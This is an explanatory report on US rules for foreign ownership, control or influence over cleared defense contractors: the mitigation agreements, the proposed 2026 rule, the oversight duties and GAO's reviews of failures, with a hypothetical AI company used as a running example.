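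DCSA invalidates the clearance if negotiations fail or if a foreign deal closes before the company has an acceptable plan. The company can then continue existing work if the contracting agency agrees, but it cannot bid on or receive new classified contracts. Under the manual, it also cannot receive new classified material, which, as Jones points out, can stall contracts already under way.

DCSA revokes the clearance if no safeguards can remove the possibility of unauthorized access or harm to classified contracts. The company must then return its classified material or dispose of it as instructed.

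### The separate review of foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies that includes the Defense Department and is chaired by the Treasury Department, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. It examines particular transactions, whether or not the US company does classified work. For as long as a company has a clearance, DCSA examines all of its foreign ties, including loans and customers that may involve no transaction for CFIUS to review.

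The FOCI and CFIUS reviews have separate legal authorities and deadlines, and approval in one does not guarantee approval in the other. DCSA tells the Pentagon's CFIUS team about the company's clearance by the tenth day of a CFIUS review, and alerts the team if it learns of a deal that the parties have not filed with CFIUS. CFIUS cannot impose measures for a risk that another law already addresses adequately, so a good FOCI plan can reduce the measures it needs to impose.

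Winston & Strawn's *CFIUS Publishes New FAQs Regarding Mandatory Filings and Disclosure Requirements* explains that CFIUS can also request information about every foreign investor in a transaction, including a fund's limited partners. When a deal requires a filing in advance, postponing the investor's control rights does not postpone the deadline. In the law firm's example, an investor buys 25 percent of a company on July 1 but agrees not to receive control rights until the review is over, and the parties must still file by June 1.

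### The 2026 proposal to cover unclassified contracts

DCSA currently addresses FOCI only when a contractor needs access to classified information, according to McGuireWoods' *DoW Proposed Rule Would Impose New FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026). On May 7, the Pentagon proposed a much wider rule in the Federal Register (2026). It would carry out section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 and a related provision from the following year.

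The rule would apply to contracts and subcontracts worth more than $5 million, even if they involve nothing classified. Companies would have to file Standard Form 328 and identify their beneficial owners, meaning the people or entities that ultimately control the shares. Contracting officers could not award or extend a contract unless the company was listed as "eligible" in DCSA's system. If DCSA's review led the contracting office to find a risk that safeguards could reduce, the company would have to agree to those safeguards and put them in place within 90 days of the award.

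Commercial products and services would be exempt unless a senior defense official found that the contract posed a risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. An AI company selling the Pentagon ordinary access to its model would be exempt by default, but could lose the exemption if the model handled sensitive data. The Pentagon had not yet named the official who would decide.

The Pentagon's estimate of 37,740 affected companies, usually rounded to 38,000, is rough. The Pentagon found an average of 3,774 companies with qualifying awards, assumed two bidders for each award, and multiplied the result by five subcontractors. This includes the losing bidders' subcontractors but leaves out the bidders themselves. Counting both bidders but only the winner's subcontractors would give 26,418. Either number could include the same subcontractor several times, and neither includes companies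 with commercial contracts that lose their exemption.

The increase would be large in any case. Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025) reports that DCSA had mainly been reviewing about 1,200 companies a year for FOCI. The Pentagon argues that foreign adversaries have used unclassified contracts to reach sensitive information and technology, and that the risk comes from a supplier's ownership, regardless of what it sells.

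Contract lawyers and procurement groups objected that the rule could delay purchases and that the commercial exemption was unclear, according to Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*. The complaint about the exemption seems fair, because the Pentagon could not estimate how many commercial contracts the rule would cover. Delays also seem likely unless DCSA gets more staff, since it already reviews cleared facilities less often than it should. The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, with 36 comments, and the rule was still a proposal in mid-July.

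## Choosing the agreement that limits a foreign investor

When DCSA finds that a foreign investor has power over a company, the company must propose a way to limit that power. The federal regulation offers five standard instruments, from a short board resolution to a transfer of the investor's shares to American trustees. The choice usually depends on whether the investor is entitled to a board seat and whether it effectively controls the company.

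DCSA can add conditions to any of the five. White & Case's *FOCI Update*, a law firm's 2023 account, reports that since 2015 the agency has paid less attention to the percentage of foreign ownership and more to the overall risk. The firm found that cases involving foreign influence generally took more than a year. Requests to change the standard terms were one cause of delay.

### The five instruments compared

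These agreements involve two kinds of director. Inside directors represent the foreign owner, while outside directors are cleared US citizens, approved by DCSA, who have no ties to the company or the owner. The table combines the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations with DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, the agency's guide to its templates.

| Instrument | Usual trigger | Board | Votes the owner keeps | What the owner may learn | Classified information the company may receive |
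|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Foreign shares without a right to a board seat | No change | All | Whatever its rights as a shareholder allow | Anything up to its clearance level |
| Security control agreement | A right to a board seat, without control | At least one outside director | All | Business information, through its inside directors | Anything up to its clearance level |
| Special security agreement | Effective ownership or control | More outside than inside directors | All, but it cannot have a majority of the board | Business information, through its inside directors | Proscribed information usually requires a national interest determination |
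| Proxy agreement | Effective ownership or control | At least three proxy holders and no inside directors | Approval of a few major decisions | Financial reports and answers to written questions | Anything up to its clearance level |
| Voting trust | Effective ownership or control | Three trustees and no inside directors | Approval of a few major decisions | Much the same as under a proxy agreement | Anything up to its clearance level |

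None of these instruments entitles the owner to classified information. All except the board resolution require a permanent committee of cleared directors to oversee security.

### Board resolution

In DCSA's example, a British citizen owns 10 percent of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. The company's board adopts a resolution that names the shareholder, describes the shares and acknowledges the company's security obligations. The resolution also certifies that the shareholder will not have access to classified information and that the company can effectively prevent such access. Every director and key manager receives a copy, and each year the board certifies to the government that the resolution is still effective.

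The investor gives up no votes. A resolution is therefore suitable only when the investor has little power to begin with.

### Security control agreement

In DCSA's example of a security control agreement, a Danish corporation owns 25 percent of a company's voting stock and can appoint someone to its board. The company must then have at least one outside director, and DCSA can require more. The outside directors are meant to balance the inside directors, according to *DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023), a presentation by the head of the agency's vetting division.

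An outside director must live in the United States, hold a clearance at the company's level and have had no previous involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. DCSA can also consider how many other boards the candidate sits on.

The inside director, who represents the foreign investor, can take part in decisions about budgets, products and executives. Because Americans still control the company, the agreement doesn't restrict the kinds of classified information the company can receive, so it can do Top Secret work without a national interest determination.

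### Special security agreement

A special security agreement is for a company that a foreign investor effectively owns or controls. The investor can still take part directly in business decisions but cannot hold a majority of board seats.

DCSA's standard board has three outside directors, one or two cleared officers of the company, and one or two inside directors. The procedures manual requires the outside directors to outnumber the inside directors, and DCSA decides whether they must also be a majority of the whole board. The outside directors have a majority on the smallest standard board, which has five seats, but need one more vote to win a decision on the largest, which has seven.

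The drawback is that the company usually needs a separate government finding before it can receive proscribed information, such as Top Secret documents or compartmented intelligence.

### Proxy agreement

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares but transfers its voting rights to at least three cleared US citizens. All of these proxy holders join the board and can appoint or remove the other directors.

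DCSA's template *Proxy Agreement* lets the owner nominate the first proxy holders, subject to DCSA's approval. After that, the remaining proxy holders nominate any replacement. The owner can veto a nominee without giving a reason, but if it vetoes three in a row, the third nominee gets the seat with DCSA's approval unless the owner appeals for reasonable cause. The owner can remove a proxy holder for gross negligence or willful misconduct. It can also remove one for breaching the agreement, but only with DCSA's permission.

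Proxy holders must put the US national interest first. They must act in the best interests of the company and its shareholders where that is consistent with the national interest. They must also protect the owner's legitimate economic interests and report any improper attempt by the owner to influence them.

The template requires the owner's written approval for:

- selling or disposing of the company's capital assets or business
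- pledging or mortgaging its assets, except to raise working capital or pay for capital improvements
- a merger, consolidation or reorganization
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

The owner can also initiate any of these actions by written request. The proxy holders must then consult the owner to make sure that the action complies with US law, and take the steps needed to recommend, authorize or approve it. An owner with no say in the company's daily business could therefore still have the company dissolved. This may give the owner some informal influence, because proxy holders who want the business to survive have a reason to keep the owner satisfied.

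The owner may receive dividends, along with financial data and an annual audit report from which the proxy holders have removed anything it is not allowed to see. It can submit written questions about the financial reports. The proxy holders schedule a meeting with the owner at least once a year, with an agenda that DCSA has approved. The owner's suggestions at the meeting are not binding. The owner can sell its shares, but DCSA must be notified before the sales agreement is signed.

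The company must also be able to operate as a viable business independently of its owner. That could be difficult for an AI company that trains its models in its foreign parent's data centers.

### Voting trust

A voting trust has nearly the same terms as a proxy agreement, except that the owner also transfers legal title to its shares to the trustees. This gives the company no more access to classified information, so the owner has little reason to prefer a trust.

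### Choosing between a voice and access

A controlling foreign owner usually has to choose between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement. A special security agreement lets the owner keep a say on the board but restricts the company's access to proscribed information. A proxy agreement avoids that restriction, but the owner loses its say on the board.

A special security agreement is normally the better choice for a company that does only ordinary Secret work. Ordinary Secret information is not proscribed, so the owner can keep its board seats without the company losing any contracts. A company that sells mainly to intelligence agencies may prefer a proxy agreement, because it can then compete for their contracts without waiting for a national interest determination.

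The owner's reasons for investing also matter. A pension fund that wants dividends loses little under a proxy agreement, but a technology company that planned to combine its research with the American company's would lose much of what it paid for.

A corporate group may not have to use the same agreement for all its businesses. The regulation allows combinations of measures, and DCSA recognizes in its proxy template that other companies under the same parent may have their own agreements. In principle, a group could put its intelligence work in a subsidiary under a proxy agreement and keep its Secret work in another under a special security agreement. Each subsidiary would need its own board and enough independence to satisfy DCSA.

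The choice of instrument also affects any US parent companies of the cleared business. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Process*, companies under a board resolution or security control agreement must formally exclude their US parents from classified information. The other three instruments don't require this, probably because the parents themselves sign them.

### National interest determinations

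A national interest determination is the government's finding that a company under a special security agreement may receive proscribed information. The need for one can arise when a company first applies for a clearance, when it seeks a new contract or when a foreign buyer acquires it. The regulation sets out these steps:

1. A contracting agency requires the company to have access to proscribed information, and the government proposes or already uses a special security agreement.
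2. The cognizant security agency, which for most contractors is the Defense Department, decides whether access would be consistent with US national security interests, unless the company is exempt.
3. If another agency controls the information, the department asks it to concur.
4. The department tells the company and the contracting agency the result. The company can start using each category as soon as it is approved, even if decisions on others are pending.

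| Category | Agency that must concur with the Defense Department |
|---|---|
| Top Secret information | None |
| Special access programs | None |
| Sensitive compartmented information | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Restricted Data | Department of Energy |
| Communications security information | National Security Agency |

An AI company working with an intelligence agency might need several of these approvals. For example, if it had to read intelligence reports and hold the keys to an encrypted network, both the intelligence director's office and the National Security Agency would have to agree.

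A determination can cover a single contract or a whole program or project. Once another agency has concurred, renewing a contract or the special security agreement does not require its concurrence again unless the access requirements change. The government must reconsider the company's access if it learns of damaging information about the company, a new threat or a material change in foreign ownership, or if the company's security record becomes less than satisfactory.

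The procedures manual describes an older process, in which the contracting agency makes the determination. That agency has 30 days to decide or to ask the controlling agency, which then has another 30 days. DCSA's guide also assigns the decision to the contracting agency. The regulation's version is more recent, because the manual's procedures date from 2014 and its 2021 revision was only administrative. Under either version, a company needs the contracting agency's support, because the process starts with that agency's requirement for access.

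If the government refuses, the manual suggests changing the contract, transferring it to another company, or replacing the special security agreement with a proxy agreement or voting trust. Even a favorable determination does not allow the company to show its foreign owner anything classified.

### The exemption for companies owned in allied countries

Some companies under special security agreements do not need a national interest determination. Since October 1, 2020, Section 842 of Public Law 115-232, the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, has exempted certain members of the "national technology and industrial base" from the requirement. The base now covers the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A US subsidiary qualifies only if all of its parent companies, up to the ultimate one, are in those countries.

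A company with a British parent can therefore qualify, but one with a Danish parent cannot, even though Denmark is also a NATO ally. A company whose British parent belongs to a Japanese group would not qualify either.

Congressional negotiators called the determinations "a particularly urgent problem" in an explanation reprinted in Wifcon's *Removal of National Interest Determination Requirements for Certain Entities*. The Defense Department had acknowledged in 2014 that significant delays were preventing work on contracts and raising costs. The exemption removes only the determination, so the company must still follow its special security agreement, including the limits on its owner's board seats.

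### Influence without ownership

Taking away votes does not help when a foreign lender, customer or supplier has power over a company, so the regulation suggests measures aimed at the source of the influence:

- changing or ending a loan or other contract
- resolving problem debt
- reducing or diversifying foreign income
- showing that the company can survive financially without the foreign party
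- giving particular directors or a special committee responsibility for overseeing classified work
- separating the business unit that does the classified work, either physically or within the organization

If a foreign bank can take over an AI company's operations after a missed loan payment, the company could remove that right from the loan or refinance with an American bank. If a foreign customer provides a third of the company's revenue, separating the defense unit might help, but only if the unit could survive losing that customer.

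DCSA can also require a special board resolution, which adds operational safeguards to an ordinary board resolution. White & Case reported that special board resolutions had become increasingly common. The firm gave foreign suppliers and relationships with countries such as China or Russia as possible reasons for requiring one.

According to ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide by a compliance consultancy, the current template requires a company to list its foreign investors, foreign creditors, controlled subsidiaries, and foreign suppliers for classified contracts. The company must also have a plan to keep foreign software or products from endangering that work. Unless the contracting agency opts out, the company must tell it in writing about any foreign supplier's technology used on its contract. An AI company that included a foreign firm's software in a classified product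 would therefore have to disclose it, even if all its shareholders were American.

A special board resolution does not require outside directors. The senior management official and the facility security officer are responsible for carrying it out, and the company certifies each year that its lists are accurate.

### Limited clearances for companies that will not mitigate

In exceptional circumstances, a company that cannot or will not limit foreign influence may receive a limited clearance for one narrowly defined contract or purpose. Access must be essential to the contract and consistent with US national security. The United States must normally also have an industrial security agreement with the investor's country. Without one, the regulation requires extraordinary circumstances and a compelling need.

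The procedures manual describes four cases:

- A joint venture established in the United States supports a cooperative weapons program with other governments.
- A foreign government wants to give the US subsidiary of one of its companies access to that government's own classified information.
- A foreign-owned freight company transports goods for the government that sponsors it.
- A US agency has a compelling need for a company that fits none of the other cases, and a senior official accepts in writing the risk of leaving the foreign influence in place.

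The fourth case is the most relevant to an AI company. It could apply if an agency urgently needed a model that only one foreign-controlled firm could supply. The agency could share only what the contract required, and the restrictions would apply to all of the firm's employees, including US citizens. The limited clearance would end when the agency no longer needed the model. A company owned or controlled by a foreign government cannot get a limited clearance if it needs access to proscribed information.

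### The example company with three levels of foreign ownership

The nine-director AI company from the earlier examples has a Secret contract that involves no proscribed information. In this example, it has only one foreign investor at a time, and Americans own the remaining shares. The chief executive chairs the board and holds a clearance. The table shows a possible board at each level of foreign ownership, with two options for the largest stake.

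| Foreign stake | Instrument | Inside directors | Outside directors or proxy holders | Cleared officers | Other directors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8%, no seat | Board resolution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 14%, one seat | Security control agreement | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 55% | Special security agreement | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 55% | Proxy agreement | 0 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |

If the sovereign fund had only its 8 percent stake, the company would probably need a board resolution. If the fund also had special rights, DCSA might require the company to remove them or adopt a special board resolution.

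Because the foreign company owns 14 percent and has a board seat, a security control agreement would be the natural choice. The regulation requires an outside director with no previous involvement in the company, so none of the existing directors could serve in that role. One of them would have to leave, or the board would have to grow to ten.

If the same investor raised its stake to 55 percent, the company could propose a special security agreement. On DCSA's largest standard board, the investor would have two of the seven seats, or 29 percent. The standard board has no room for most of the existing directors, including any who represent the American shareholders, so keeping them would require a customized agreement.

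Under a proxy agreement, the investor would have no representatives. The proxy holders would vote the investor's 55 percent and, if a simple majority of votes elects directors, could choose the whole board. DCSA's template is written for a company whose foreign investor owns all the voting shares, so the parties would also have to agree on the rights of the Americans who own the other 45 percent.

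The special security agreement would be enough for the present contract. If the company later wanted Top Secret work, it would need a national interest determination or an exemption. It might then consider a proxy agreement, but the investor would have to decide whether the new work was worth losing its two board seats.

### How many companies have these agreements

In the latest official total, from 2022, DCSA reported more than 600 facilities under some form of mitigation, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2022). That is about 5 percent of the cleared facilities GAO counted in 2026. There may be fewer agreements than facilities, because one company can have several facilities.

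These figures, which leave out board resolutions, are for 2011 and come from the Defense Department's 2014 interim rule. No later official breakdown by instrument appears to be public.

| Instrument | Companies | Needed Secret access | Needed Top Secret access | Average outside directors or proxy holders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security control agreement | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Special security agreement | 16 | 12 | 4 | 3 |
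| Proxy agreement | 9 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Voting trust | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |

All nine companies with proxy agreements needed Top Secret access, while three-quarters of those with special security agreements needed only Secret. This fits the trade-off between the foreign investor's say in the company and the company's access to classified information. The figures may cover only agreements made that year, since the department used them to estimate a year's spending on background investigations, so they are a poor basis for measuring growth since 2011.

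ISI, which sells help with these requirements, says the special board resolution is the most common instrument, citing government training material. This is plausible because many companies have small foreign investors or foreign suppliers, but ISI gives no count.

DCSA's workload could rise sharply if the government extends its reviews to unclassified contracts. In *Section 847 Expanding FOCI 2024* (2024), DCSA expected to process 43,000 companies, up from 2,500. Its counterintelligence staff would grow from 10 analysts to 80, but their annual reviews of companies under foreign influence would rise from just over 200 to 4,300. Each analyst would have about 54 reviews a year instead of a little over 20, and 12 days for each instead of 25.

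Congress may widen the reviews further. Covington's *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defense bill would lower the contract threshold from $5 million to $500,000. As of July 2026, the full Senate had not yet voted on the bill.

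## Running a company under an agreement, and how such arrangements have failed

A mitigation agreement limits a foreign owner's power, but people inside the company must apply those limits in daily business. Every instrument except the simple board resolution requires a security committee, procedures for contact with the owner and a yearly report to the government. The outside directors, proxy holders or voting trustees on the board do most of this work. DCSA must approve all of them, so this section calls them "approved directors".

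### The government security committee

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, this government security committee consists of the approved directors and any cleared company officers who sit on the board, unless DCSA agrees otherwise. The foreign owner's inside directors are not members. A cleared chair who is not an officer would need DCSA's agreement to join.

In the nine-director AI company, the size of the committee would depend on the agreement. Under a security control agreement with a 14 percent investor, the committee would consist of one outside director and the chief executive, and neither could outvote the other. Under a special security agreement with a 55 percent owner, the board would shrink to seven directors, and all except the owner's two inside directors would sit on the committee. Under a proxy agreement, the board would keep nine directors, but only the three proxy holders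 and the chief executive would sit on the committee.

The committee makes sure the company has rules for protecting classified information, investigates violations promptly and reports them. The Defense Department's procedures manual extends this to unclassified information under export controls, and has the committee appoint a technology control officer. The committee must also keep classified work going by preventing the company from taking action "deemed adverse to performance on classified contracts," but it does not decide whether a contract is a good idea.

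The facility security officer advises the committee, attends its meetings and works under its authority. Management chooses the officer, but the committee's chair must approve any appointment or replacement. The officer needs support from people outside management, as a case in GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) illustrates. At a company under a special security agreement, the president overruled a security officer who wanted a new procedure. The officer was confident enough to complain to the outside directors, who ordered the change and let the company's managers believe it was their own idea.

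### A working year

In *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, DCSA says it expects approved directors to attend board and committee meetings every quarter. The table shows how these meetings fit with the company's other duties.

| When | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every day | The company applies the agreement and its supplementary plans | The facility security officer |
| Before a visit to or from the owner | Someone decides whether the visit may go ahead | An approved director, or the security officer if the directors have delegated the decision |
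| Every quarter | The board and the security committee meet | The approved directors and other members |
| Once a year | The company sends DCSA a compliance report | The committee's chair |
| At least once a year | DCSA meets the committee to review the agreement | DCSA, the committee and the security officer |

A quarterly committee meeting would normally cover recent contacts with the owner, any security violations, and requests to share services or staff. The security officer prepares much of this material, so the directors depend heavily on what the officer notices and chooses to report.

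The annual report must explain in detail how the company is meeting its obligations. It lists changes to security procedures, key managers, board members, ownership and organization. It must also describe every breach of the agreement, including accidental ones, and what the company did to prevent another. DCSA keeps the report for 15 years. One weakness is that the chair is partly reporting on the committee's own performance.

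At the annual meeting, DCSA and the committee discuss whether the company has complied, what practical problems the agreement causes and whether any controls need to change. Without waiting for the meeting, the approved directors must make sure DCSA learns of any known attempt to violate the agreement, export-control laws or the security terms of a government contract.

### Contacts with the owner

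The agreements do not stop a company from doing business with its foreign owner. Employees of the two firms may meet to sell products, repair equipment or develop technology together, as long as they follow the visit procedures in the agreement and have any export license they need.

Companies under these agreements can still have a lot of contact with their foreign owners. GAO examined one company under a special security agreement that recorded 236 visits in a year, lasting about seven days on average, so four or five visits were under way on a typical day. Another company under such an agreement recorded 44 visits in a year. A company under a proxy agreement, which is supposed to keep the owner much further away, approved 322 requests for contact in a year, and 94 of those covered repeated contacts over the next three months. Another proxy company logged 1,912 telephone contacts.

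These numbers show how hard it would be for a director who visits four times a year to know what people discussed, though they don't show that anyone revealed a secret. Reports written after visits were meant to solve this problem, but most of those GAO read listed only the participants' names and the program's title. At three companies, the only records were the forms approving the visits.

According to GAO, the Defense Department later tightened the procedure by requiring approved directors to review the contact reports and encouraging them to interview a random sample of the people involved. Companies also began keeping emails for the directors to review. The department refused to make directors approve every visit themselves because it considered delegation reasonable in many cases.

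### The four supplementary plans

The agreement sets general limits, and up to four supplementary plans apply them to the company's offices, computers and staff. If DCSA requires these plans, it does not treat the foreign influence as resolved until it has approved them. The company can revise a plan with DCSA's approval, without renegotiating the agreement.

| Plan | What it is meant to stop | Typical measures | Example at an AI company |
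|---|---|---|---|
| Technology control plan | Foreign employees and visitors seeing information they are not authorized to see | Distinctive badges, escorts, separate work areas, security briefings | A visiting engineer from the parent cannot enter the room where staff test a military model |
| Electronic communications plan | Classified information reaching the owner over shared networks | Firewalls, separate email servers, limits on remote administration | The parent's IT staff cannot log in to the company's protected servers |
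| Affiliated operations plan | The owner gaining access or influence through shared services and business deals | Written rules and advance approval | The parent cannot take over the company's payroll or data storage without permission |
| Facilities location plan | The owner's staff working close enough to see or overhear protected work | Separate premises, and DCSA's review of any nearby offices | The two companies do not share a floor |

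The technology control plan applies to all non-citizens, whether or not they work for the owner. Non-citizens may receive only the specific information that the US government has authorized for them, for example through an export license. The plan would therefore also cover a foreign researcher hired directly by the AI company.

The company must give DCSA a diagram for the electronic communications plan, showing which networks it shares with the owner and which it protects. The procedures manual requires this plan under a special security agreement, proxy agreement or voting trust, but does not mention security control agreements. The regulation makes no such distinction, so a company with a minority foreign investor and a security control agreement should expect DCSA to ask for a plan too.

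The affiliated operations plan could matter most to an AI company. If a foreign parent supplies the data center where the company trains its models, the parent could delay a classified project by withdrawing computing power, even if it never saw a classified file. The security committee and DCSA must approve such services in advance. They would need to consider whether the parent's staff could read the data and whether the company could find another supplier.

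The plans are better at preventing careless disclosure than deliberate leaks. GAO pointed out in 1996 that an employee who intended to leak information could do so more easily by telephone, fax or modem than in person. In 2005, GAO reported that some agreements still had no provisions for monitoring email or other internet traffic, although the government's counterintelligence staff had warned that foreign attempts to collect information online were increasing.

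### What the owner still receives

Every agreement lets the owner receive unclassified financial results. Any inside directors it appoints also hear the board's unclassified business discussions.

An owner can also obtain unclassified technology legally. GAO (1996) described two US companies under special security agreements. Their owners used export licenses to get technology that gave the companies their competitive advantage. Executives at both companies did not want to share it, but the owners insisted. One company later competed for a US Army contract against its owner, which was offering the company's technology.

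No one had to mishandle a classified document for this to happen. An AI company could lose an unclassified training method to its owner in the same way. If the transfer complied with export law, the security committee would have no obvious reason to object.

### Choosing, paying and removing approved directors

The foreign owner usually proposes the proxy holders, trustees or outside directors, and DCSA decides whether to accept them. Under the regulation, proxy holders and trustees must be able to insulate the company from its owner, while outside directors must only be able to separate the owner from the company's classified work.

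The ban on previous involvement with the company or the owner does not cover earlier service as an approved director, so a company can keep experienced people. But a director who has worked with the same managers for many years may become less willing to challenge them.

The regulation does not set the approved directors' pay. At the companies in the 1996 review, they received between $1,500 and $75,000 a year, usually for attending four meetings. When government officials suggested that directors at two companies monitor more closely, some refused, saying that they had held important positions in government and industry and that such detailed checks were not their role.

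At the time, the special security agreements GAO examined let the owner replace any board member for any reason. One owner used this power to dismiss two successive presidents of its US company. The first said he lost his job for trying to enforce the agreement. The second contested his dismissal because the owner had not told the outside directors in advance. The owner attributed both dismissals to poor business results, and the outside directors agreed.

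GAO did not decide who was right. A president who enforces an agreement can also run a business badly, so the outside directors needed to know enough about the company's finances to judge the owner's explanation themselves. The Defense Department was already planning to require government approval for such removals in new special security agreements.

The government had little power to remove a passive director. A 1993 survey by the Defense Intelligence Agency and DCSA's predecessor found that most agreements did not mention this power. The government could end a special security agreement, but the company would then lose its clearance and all its classified work would stop. GAO recommended that the department be able to demand an individual director's resignation. The department declined, saying directors already signed a certificate accepting their responsibilities.

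### Whom approved directors answer to

DCSA says approved directors must act in what they believe to be the company's best interests, consistent with US national security. ISI Defense's *How FOCI Boards Work* says that when an outside director's ordinary duties conflict with the regulatory duty to insulate the company from foreign influence, the regulatory duty comes first.

Some conflicts are therefore easy to resolve. If sharing the owner's email system would save money but expose classified work, the directors must refuse.

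Running a company under an agreement is harder when directors and officials disagree about what security requires. GAO (1996) described a proxy holder who was also the company's part-time chief executive. He received about $272,000 a year for an average of eight days' work a month in the two roles, while the fee for a proxy holder was $50,000. He had been a director of a joint venture with the foreign owner, which should have disqualified him, but he had not told the government about it.

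Investigators later looked into possible violations of this company's proxy agreement. The proxy holders refused to let them interview employees without company supervision, citing their duty to the company. An assistant secretary of defense concluded that the refusal broke the company's agreement with the department. The government had also decided that the chief executive was ineligible to be a proxy holder, but he kept the position.

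The episode shows that a rule giving security priority is not enough if the directors apply it themselves and face no personal penalty for getting it wrong. It is also hard for directors to be loyal to the government's interests when they earn most of their income from running the company. At another proxy company, the chief executive earned about $113,000 in that job and $22,000 for serving as a proxy holder.

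In practice, approved directors answer to several parties, each with only partial information. The owner nominates them but cannot see the classified work. DCSA can see that work but may meet the directors only once a year. The company's managers see the directors more often, but the directors are supposed to supervise those managers.

### What GAO's reviews found

Early evidence was limited to what officials knew. According to testimony summarized in GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1990), defense officials knew of no case in which a special security agreement had led to a leak of classified information. But most of the current and former officials GAO consulted thought the policy could not cope with the number of agreements and the amount of information at risk. The absence of known leaks is only weak reassurance, because a company may never discover that a foreign intelligence service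 has targeted it.

GAO has since published four reviews that help show how well the arrangements work. It looked closely at what directors did in the 1996 review and mainly examined the government's oversight in the later ones.

| Year | Evidence | Main findings | Defense Department's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 14 companies | Most approved directors did little to oversee security or management | Agreed with the general aim but considered the specific changes unnecessary |
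| 2005 | 27 case files and interviews | Companies reported foreign ties late, and the government did not know how many were under agreements | Rejected seven recommendations and partly accepted one |
| 2018 | 13 facilities under agreements | The government analyzed foreign ties better but could not review most cleared facilities | Accepted the one recommendation |
| 2026 | 12 focus groups with 80 DCSA staff, and agency records | Staff lacked good tools for analyzing risk, and many reviews were overdue | Accepted all four recommendations |

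In August 1994, 54 foreign-owned contractors operated under special security agreements, proxy agreements or voting trusts. They held 657 classified contracts worth $5.4 billion. For its 1996 review, GAO examined 14 companies, including five that foreign governments wholly or partly owned. It interviewed managers and directors, and read board minutes, visit logs and international telephone bills. The sample was not random, so we cannot estimate from it what share of all such companies had the same problems.

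Approved directors appeared to be active in both management and security at only two of the 14 companies. At six, their monitoring ranged from limited to almost nonexistent. They left most of the work to security officers, some of whom were secretaries or company lawyers. These officers often did not know enough about the technology to judge whether a conversation had gone beyond what was permitted.

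GAO also found that exceptions were common. Twelve of the 33 companies under special security agreements were working on at least 47 contracts involving Top Secret or other proscribed information. A 1991 policy required a separate national interest determination for each highly classified contract the military awarded such a company, but GAO found only one determination. Officials said the other 46 contracts predated the policy or continued older work.

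The department eventually carried out four of GAO's eight recommendations, at least in part. It held a training workshop for approved directors, strengthened their review of contact reports, required companies to include the results of their own security inspections in the annual report, and gave the directors a say in dismissing the security officer. It rejected recommendations that directors approve all visits, certify their independence every year, sign a detailed list of duties, and disclose any financial help from the owner in the annual report.

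The department argued that companies already had to disclose foreign loans on another form. GAO replied that companies had often ignored that requirement. A yearly question about loans would have taken little time to answer, so GAO seems to have had the better argument.

In the 2005 review, the main problem was that the government learned about foreign ties too late. One company took 21 months to report foreign influence after awarding a subcontract to a foreign firm. Another hired a foreign national as its president, and the government found out nine months later from the company's website. A foreign national sat on a third company's board for 15 months before GAO's auditors told the government.

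GAO also found two foreign-owned companies that appeared to have kept working before any agreement was in place, one for two months and the other for at least six. Neither lost its clearance in the meantime. Two government inspectors said they had not held the required annual meetings with companies they oversaw. Field offices kept compliance reports in paper files, and headquarters did not compare them to look for common problems.

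The department insisted that its process was adequate and said that fewer than 3 percent of cleared companies had any foreign-influence measures. GAO questioned the figure because the government did not have a full count. By April 2018, however, the department had carried out 13 of the 16 recommendations from this review and a related one in 2004.

GAO's *Protecting Classified Information* (2018) found improvements. Since 2008, a headquarters division had brought together specialists to analyze foreign ties. Field staff received a weekly internal bulletin about business deals that might require an agreement, so they no longer had to rely entirely on companies to report them. The specialists had supplied a written analysis in seven of the 13 case files GAO examined.

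But the agency was unable to review about 60 percent of cleared facilities in fiscal year 2016. It also planned to replace its general compliance checks with reviews based on particular threats, but had not decided what staff it needed or how it would work with other agencies. GAO recommended that it settle both questions.

**The 2026 review.** Staffing remained a problem. According to GAO, DCSA completed only about a third of its required security reviews in fiscal year 2023. That year, DCSA proposed three options for hiring more staff, but the Pentagon office responsible for the program had adopted none of them by September 2025. The office said the proposal had not shown a clear enough connection to policy requirements.

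DCSA's 2024 guidance identified foreign-influenced facilities that had gone more than 18 months without a review as a key risk. Officials said that for every year of delay, they found 1.5 to 2.5 times more security weaknesses. Facilities that wait longer may differ in other ways, so the delay may not be the only cause. When DCSA does not review a facility, the company's own committee has to do more of the checking, and the 1996 review gives reason to doubt that every committee will.

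### Owners that gained too much control

The 1996 review also contains the most detailed accounts of agreements failing inside companies. GAO did not name the companies, and some of its accounts may concern the same one. GAO documented owners exceeding their authority but did not investigate whether classified information had reached them.

In the clearest case, a company under a proxy agreement regularly sent its strategic plan and annual budget to its foreign owner for review. The agreement was supposed to limit the owner to receiving the financial benefits of ownership and approving a few major decisions, such as a merger. At least once, the owner rejected the plan and said it would keep objecting until the company agreed to work more closely with it.

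The owner also had the US company's employees represent it when it tried to buy another American aerospace firm, more than ten times the size of their own. The owner was allowed to decide on mergers, but not to direct the company's staff. The employees were in effect working for the foreign owner, though their company held its clearance on the condition that the owner did not run it.

The government learned of the problem from an anonymous tip. Neither the proxy holders nor routine inspections had uncovered it, although the company's business plans would have shown that something was wrong. At the time, inspectors checked foreign-owned companies much as they did American-owned ones, concentrating on matters such as document storage and the number of cleared staff.

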